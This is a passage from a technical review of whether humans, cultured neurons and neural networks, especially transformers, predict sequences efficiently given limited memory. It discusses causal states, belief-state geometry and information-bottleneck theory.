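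Two features of the measure weaken the conclusion that people use their memory optimally. Someone who ignores the sequence and always guesses the most common outcome has a rate of zero and the best accuracy possible at that rate, so being near the curve is evidence of efficient memory use only at higher rates. The measured rate also counts only information that shows up in the predictions, so a participant who remembered a great deal but used little of it would look efficient. The digit span result suggests that the rate does track some real capacity, but Marzen notes that the link with working memory is based on one experiment.

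The participants seem to have used a simple method. In *Humans efficiently predict in a sequence learning task*, a conference abstract on what appears to be the same study, Marzen, Ferdinand and Yu report that people typically predicted as if they were fitting a finite-order Markov model, which bases its forecast on the last few symbols. Some participants behaved more like an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network. The study used three highly artificial kinds of sequence.

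For some processes, a window of recent symbols is nearly optimal when memory is short, so a person using one could come close to the best accuracy for their rate. But such a window can't always track the causal states, so accuracy near the best doesn't show that the person has found them.

People seem to predict differently in other tasks. In *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026), participants observed a sequence in segments and then freely predicted how it would continue. A model that gave each participant a separate library of reusable pieces predicted the responses better than a baseline similar to a flexible model of short symbol strings. People may well count recent symbols when a sequence is mostly random and look for reusable patterns when it contains them.

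### How cultured neurons predict

In *Prediction in cultured cortical neural networks*, Lamberti, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) tested neurons that had never been part of a working brain circuit. They separated cortical cells from newborn rats, placed about 50,000 on each electrode array, and let them grow into random networks for at least three weeks. They then stimulated each culture for 20 hours, on average about every five seconds and never less than a second apart. Ten cultures received electrical pulses at a single electrode, and ten received flashes of light that activated neurons throughout the network. The team excluded three cultures that stopped responding, which left eight stimulated electrically and nine stimulated with light.

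The intervals between stimuli were independent draws from one distribution, so the time since the last stimulus is all that matters for predicting the next one. This let Lamberti and colleagues use the compression theorem directly. They replaced the whole past with the time since the last stimulus and the whole future with the time until the next, then measured how much information the neural activity contained about each. To keep the calculation manageable, they used only the five most informative electrodes in each culture.

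The electrically stimulated cultures reached 66.7% (± 8) of the highest predictive information possible given how much they remembered, and the light-stimulated cultures reached 30.4% (± 6). Marzen later cited this experiment as evidence that cultured neurons predict efficiently. That is a fair description of the electrically stimulated cultures, but it overstates how well the light-stimulated ones did.

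"Predict" here means only that the network's activity contained information about future stimuli. For electrical stimulation, this information peaked at about 1.1 seconds ahead, the most common interval between stimuli. When Lamberti and colleagues replaced the activity just after each stimulus with activity from quiet periods, the peak vanished, so most of the predictive information was in the network's immediate response to the last stimulus. Any device that reliably registers a stimulus has some information about when the next one is due, even if it does nothing we would call anticipating.

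Some evidence suggests that the electrically stimulated networks also learned. Their connections changed significantly over the 20 hours, and their predictive information came to depend less on short-term memory of recent stimuli. Neither change occurred in the light-stimulated networks. Lamberti and colleagues suggest that long-term memory made prediction more efficient. But the two groups also differed in how the stimulus reached the neurons and how quickly they responded, and the electrically stimulated networks had lost about half their responsiveness by the last hours. A cleaner test would change the connections while keeping the type of stimulation the same.

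## What the theory implies about the inside of neural networks

Electrodes pick up only part of the information about the past that a culture of neurons keeps. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every internal value, so they can check which pasts the network distinguishes. The theory predicts which ones it should distinguish if it predicts as well as possible.

### From the next token to the whole future

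Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, but they also need information about what comes after it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains why. One of its examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit forever, seen by an observer who starts watching at an unknown point.

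After 01, the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, because the observer can't tell whether that 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The two pasts are therefore equivalent for predicting the next symbol. But if that symbol is 0, the one after it is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100, and a network that had merged the two pasts could not predict which.

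The argument works for any process. The probability of a stretch of future is the product of its next-token probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If two pasts give a stretch different probabilities, they must therefore give different probabilities for at least one token in that stretch. A network with the lowest possible loss at every position must be able to distinguish the two pasts when it predicts that token. It can permanently merge only pasts that give the same probabilities for the whole future, and the groups of such pasts are the causal states.

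This is conclusive for a recurrent network, which carries only its current state from one token to the next. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) therefore calls next-token distributions "insufficient memories for recurrent prediction". A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can use its internal vectors for all earlier tokens, so it can distinguish two pasts later even if it treated them alike at first. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis.

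Some researchers add a training objective that encourages a transformer to compress its history into one summary. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) observes that a transformer has no inherent pressure to do this, because it can look back. It borrows a method from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) that also trains the network to predict its own next internal vector from the current vector and the next token. A vector that allows this prediction can be updated without looking back, as a causal state can.

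### Reading beliefs out of a transformer

A belief state is an observer's set of probabilities η over the hidden states of the source. When symbol x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

T(x) is the table of probabilities of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. In the example, the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each hidden state. The observer knows the state after seeing 01, but after seeing 10 is left with two possible states, each with a probability of 1/2.

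A belief fixes the probabilities of the whole future, so two pasts that lead to the same belief belong to the same causal state. If the machine has no redundant hidden states, the beliefs that keep recurring after a long observation correspond one to one with the causal states. The even split after 10 occurs only while the observer is still working out where the machine is in the cycle.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes and used linear regression to look for beliefs in the residual stream, the vector at each token position that the layers read from and add to. One process, Mess3, has three hidden states, and its beliefs form a fractal inside a triangle. The researchers found this fractal in a plane within the 64-dimensional stream. But experiments on Mess3 can't show whether a network represents more than it needs to predict the next token, because the process's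 next-token probabilities already determine the belief.

A better test is the process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, because many of its 36 belief states have identical next-token predictions. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, since the last layer can drop whatever the next prediction doesn't need.

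A network can give a high R² without having learned to track beliefs. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), regression recovered beliefs with an R² of at least 0.83 before training and at least 0.998 afterwards. An untrained network's vectors depend on the recent tokens, which probably determine much of the belief. The improvement during training is better evidence of learning, and Shai and colleagues also saw an improvement.

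### When the beliefs don't fit

These networks had more than enough dimensions to represent the beliefs, because a belief over n hidden states has n − 1 free values and the processes had only three to five hidden states. For natural language or board games, Shai and colleagues expect beliefs to have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a transformer that represents them would have to compress them. They don't know what it would discard, but they point to the 2017 work on nearly maximally predictive features, from which they also took the Mess3 process.

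Marzen and Crutchfield divide the space of beliefs into small boxes. If d is the predictable information lost, the number of boxes needed grows no faster than 1/d raised to the box-counting dimension. If there are finitely many causal states, small enough boxes hold one each, and the number needed stops growing.

The amount of data also limits how small the boxes should be. With T observed symbols, one can measure the loss only to within about 1/√T, so the data cannot justify finer boxes. The number of features worth inferring then grows no faster than T raised to half the box-counting dimension. At a dimension of 1.8, ten times as much data justifies at most about eight times as many features. The Simple Nonunifilar Source needs far fewer, because its causal states, though infinite, can be listed one by one. Marzen and Crutchfield predicted that the number of inferred states would grow only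 as log T, and simulations matched this prediction.

This construction puts an upper limit on the memory a good predictor needs, but it doesn't predict what a network with too little memory will drop, because its boxes are all the same size regardless of how often a belief occurs or how much it affects the forecast. The information bottleneck does predict the order in which information is dropped, as it did for the tent map.

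A network also has to keep its compressed belief up to date. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, start from the fact that once a machine gives two pasts the same state, it also gives them the same state after any continuation they share. But if every hidden state can follow every other, each update shrinks the effect of earlier rounding errors, so about log(1/ε) bits are enough to answer any question about the future, however distant, with a relative error of about ε.

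Generating the future can take more memory than answering questions about it. A model that feeds its own output back into its state adds a small error at each step, so generating T tokens with an error of at most ε over the whole sequence can require about log(T/ε) bits of memory. For a source with two hidden states and an error of about 10%, Feng and Meng's construction uses 29 states to answer questions, 257 to generate 100 symbols and 3,139 to generate 10,000. The memory needed no longer depends on T if the allowed error is fixed per token, which is how researchers usually score language models.

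Old errors in a machine's memory don't always fade. Storing the number of 1s among the last n bits takes about log₂ n bits of memory. But when each bit is a noisy copy of the one n steps earlier, keeping the count accurate as new bits arrive takes on the order of n bits of memory, because the machine must know whether the bit about to leave the n-bit window is a 0 or a 1.

### Early tests on recurrent networks

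The first comparisons between trained networks and the theoretical limits used older architectures. Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, tested three kinds of predictor on 798 processes with at most four causal states. Each predictor trained on 2,500 symbols and then predicted the next 2,500. One kind was the reservoir computer, a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the output weights are trained.

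| Predictor | Average distance from the optimal rate–accuracy curve | Average shortfall from the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.8% | 21.5% |
| Reservoir computer | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Linear model of recent symbols | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The LSTMs came closest to the curve but were by far the least accurate. The paper's conclusion gives an average shortfall of about 5%, which doesn't fit the LSTM figure. Marzen and Crutchfield attribute the poor accuracy to overfitting but don't explain the LSTMs' efficiency. As with the human participants, a small distance from the curve is weak evidence of good compression, because a predictor that always makes the same guess can also lie on the curve.

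The rate in this experiment was the entropy of the network's guesses, each a single 0 or 1. It measures the average number of bits needed to communicate a guess and ignores everything else the network stores. In a 2023 talk, *Resource-rational prediction in real and artificial neural networks*, Marzen said that LSTMs predict as well as possible given limited memory when data are scarce. The 2022 experiment supports that only if "memory" means the guesses, and it can't show which distinctions between pasts the networks dropped.

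Marzen, Riechers and Crutchfield studied much larger processes in *Complexity-calibrated Benchmarks for Machine Learning Reveal When Next-Generation Reservoir Computer Predictions Succeed* (2023). They built random epsilon-machines from 300 candidate states, picking each transition's destination at random and discarding the states that the machine eventually stops visiting. About 80% of the states usually remained. The lowest possible error rate, which can be calculated exactly from the epsilon-machine, is close to 25% for these processes.

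Every type of network tested, including LSTMs with 110 units, made at least about 50% more errors than this minimum. That puts the error rate near 37.5%, halfway between the lowest possible rate and the 50% expected from guessing at random. For networks that see only a window of recent symbols, some of the extra error is unavoidable. Fano's inequality gives a minimum error rate based on how uncertain the next symbol remains given what the network remembers, and for these processes that uncertainty is still far above its lowest value even with a window of fifteen symbols. An LSTM has no fixed window, so its extra errors could come from training as much as from limited memory. These results date from 2023, cover only small networks, and don't identify which causal states the networks confused.

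### What transformers leave out

Sometimes the architecture determines the error. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, and the effect of each token depends on the belief before it. Attention, the part of a transformer that looks back, instead adds up a separate correction for each earlier token:

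starting belief + Σ (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The correction for each token shrinks with the token's distance. The sum of these corrections produces a fractal that differs from the true one because the sum leaves out how tokens interact. The next layer then adjusts this fractal towards the correct beliefs.

For some settings of Mess3, the corrections should alternate in sign with distance. Attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with one attention head (one set of such weights) captured the beliefs incompletely and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed the problem. The one-head transformer lost a distinction because it couldn't perform a necessary operation, so this result doesn't test the rate-distortion prediction about limited memory.

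*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives more direct evidence about which distinctions a network drops. When several hidden variables drive a sequence, a network can track their joint belief or keep a separate belief for each. With five variables of three states each, the joint belief has 242 free values, while the separate beliefs have 10 in total. Separate beliefs leave out any correlations between the variables, so they lose nothing if the variables remain independent given the tokens. The transformers learned separate beliefs early in training even when the variables were not entirely independent in this way, so they initially left out the correlations. This would be stronger support for the theory if those correlations were also the information that added least to prediction per bit of memory.

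Large language models can form beliefs about processes that appear only in a prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. The highest R² for reading out the belief ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. Yet one model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted only as accurately as a predictor using the last three to five letters. For most combinations of process and model, a simple readout from inner layers predicted better than the model's own output.

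A model can lose information between its internal vectors and its answer. Balcells and colleagues didn't try to find which distinctions disappear, and they chose processes that the models already predicted well.

When Balcells and colleagues inserted a different belief into the model's residual stream, its prediction moved towards the one that belief implied. But the next-token probabilities are part of the belief, and changing them alone could have caused this shift. They then changed the belief while holding those probabilities fixed, and activations in later layers still changed. It is still unresolved whether the rest of the belief influences predictions beyond the current position.

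Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while a hidden variable shifted its internal vectors in one of eight directions. At each token, the variable had a 95% chance of keeping its value and otherwise moved to a neighbouring value on a ring. A small transformer trained only on the text tracked the variable noisily, with an R² of 0.49. Regression on the transformer's internal vectors identified the current value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the writing model's probabilities and 12.5% for chance.

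Another transformer was trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, so there was no ring to learn. It still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original text. Most of the score therefore came from clues in the text, and less from knowing how the variable moves. The variable added only 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence per token, so the theory predicts that the network should use little memory for it. That could explain a noisy belief, but the network may also have never learned to read some of the clues. To separate these explanations, one would have to vary the network's capacity or the variable's usefulness.

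In *Memory efficiency and resource-rational encoding in sentence processing*, Xu, Dillon and Futrell (2026) restricted the memory of transformers. They added noise to the models' internal vectors and trained them to predict the next word under a limit on the total precision of their encoding. The models' representations of context became more compressed and more categorical, and the models matched human reading times better. One would expect categories if a network merges similar pasts. But nobody has an epsilon-machine for a natural language, so there is no exact solution to check the categories against.

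Hahn and Futrell's earlier networks merged the states that the exact solution for the Random Insertion Process says should be merged. But those networks were trained on a version of the bottleneck objective, with fifteen future symbols as the target, so the result doesn't show that ordinary next-token training would merge the same states.

### Where the prediction could fail

With enough memory, next-token training and the bottleneck both favour keeping the causal states. When memory is limited, they can favour keeping different information. The bottleneck gives full weight to information about the distant future, but a recurrent network has to carry that information through every step until it becomes useful.

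Suppose a network can store only one bit. It can keep a fact that will reduce uncertainty by half a bit 100 steps from now, or it can store a new fact at each step that reduces uncertainty about the next symbol by a tenth of a bit. At any one moment, the bottleneck favours the first option, because half a bit is more than a tenth. Over 100 steps, however, the new facts reduce uncertainty by ten bits in total, so next-token training favours the second. A transformer can look back at the fact in its context instead of storing it, and its limits may depend more on what it can compute from that context than on how much it can store.

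Linear regression can also miss information that a network has, so a poor fit doesn't prove that the network has dropped a distinction. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that perfectly solves the task with two random bits, even though its beliefs can't be read linearly. Experiments have found that beliefs can be read linearly from trained transformers, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

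Marzen gives another reason not to expect a network to look like the bottleneck's solution. The bottleneck's partly random assignments describe the statistics of good codes that compress many symbols together, and they are usually poor ways to compress one symbol at a time.

The coin-toss memory for the Even Process, which stores the causal state on heads and a blank on tails, shows the difference. Its rate is 0.459 bits, but its three possible values have an entropy of 1.459 bits, so storing them one at a time takes more than the 0.918 bits needed for the full causal state. A system that encodes a thousand pasts together can record the causal states of 500 and skip the rest, at an average of 0.459 bits per past. A network that must store each past separately can't save memory this way, so its best memory may have sharper categories than the bottleneck's and need more bits for the same accuracy.
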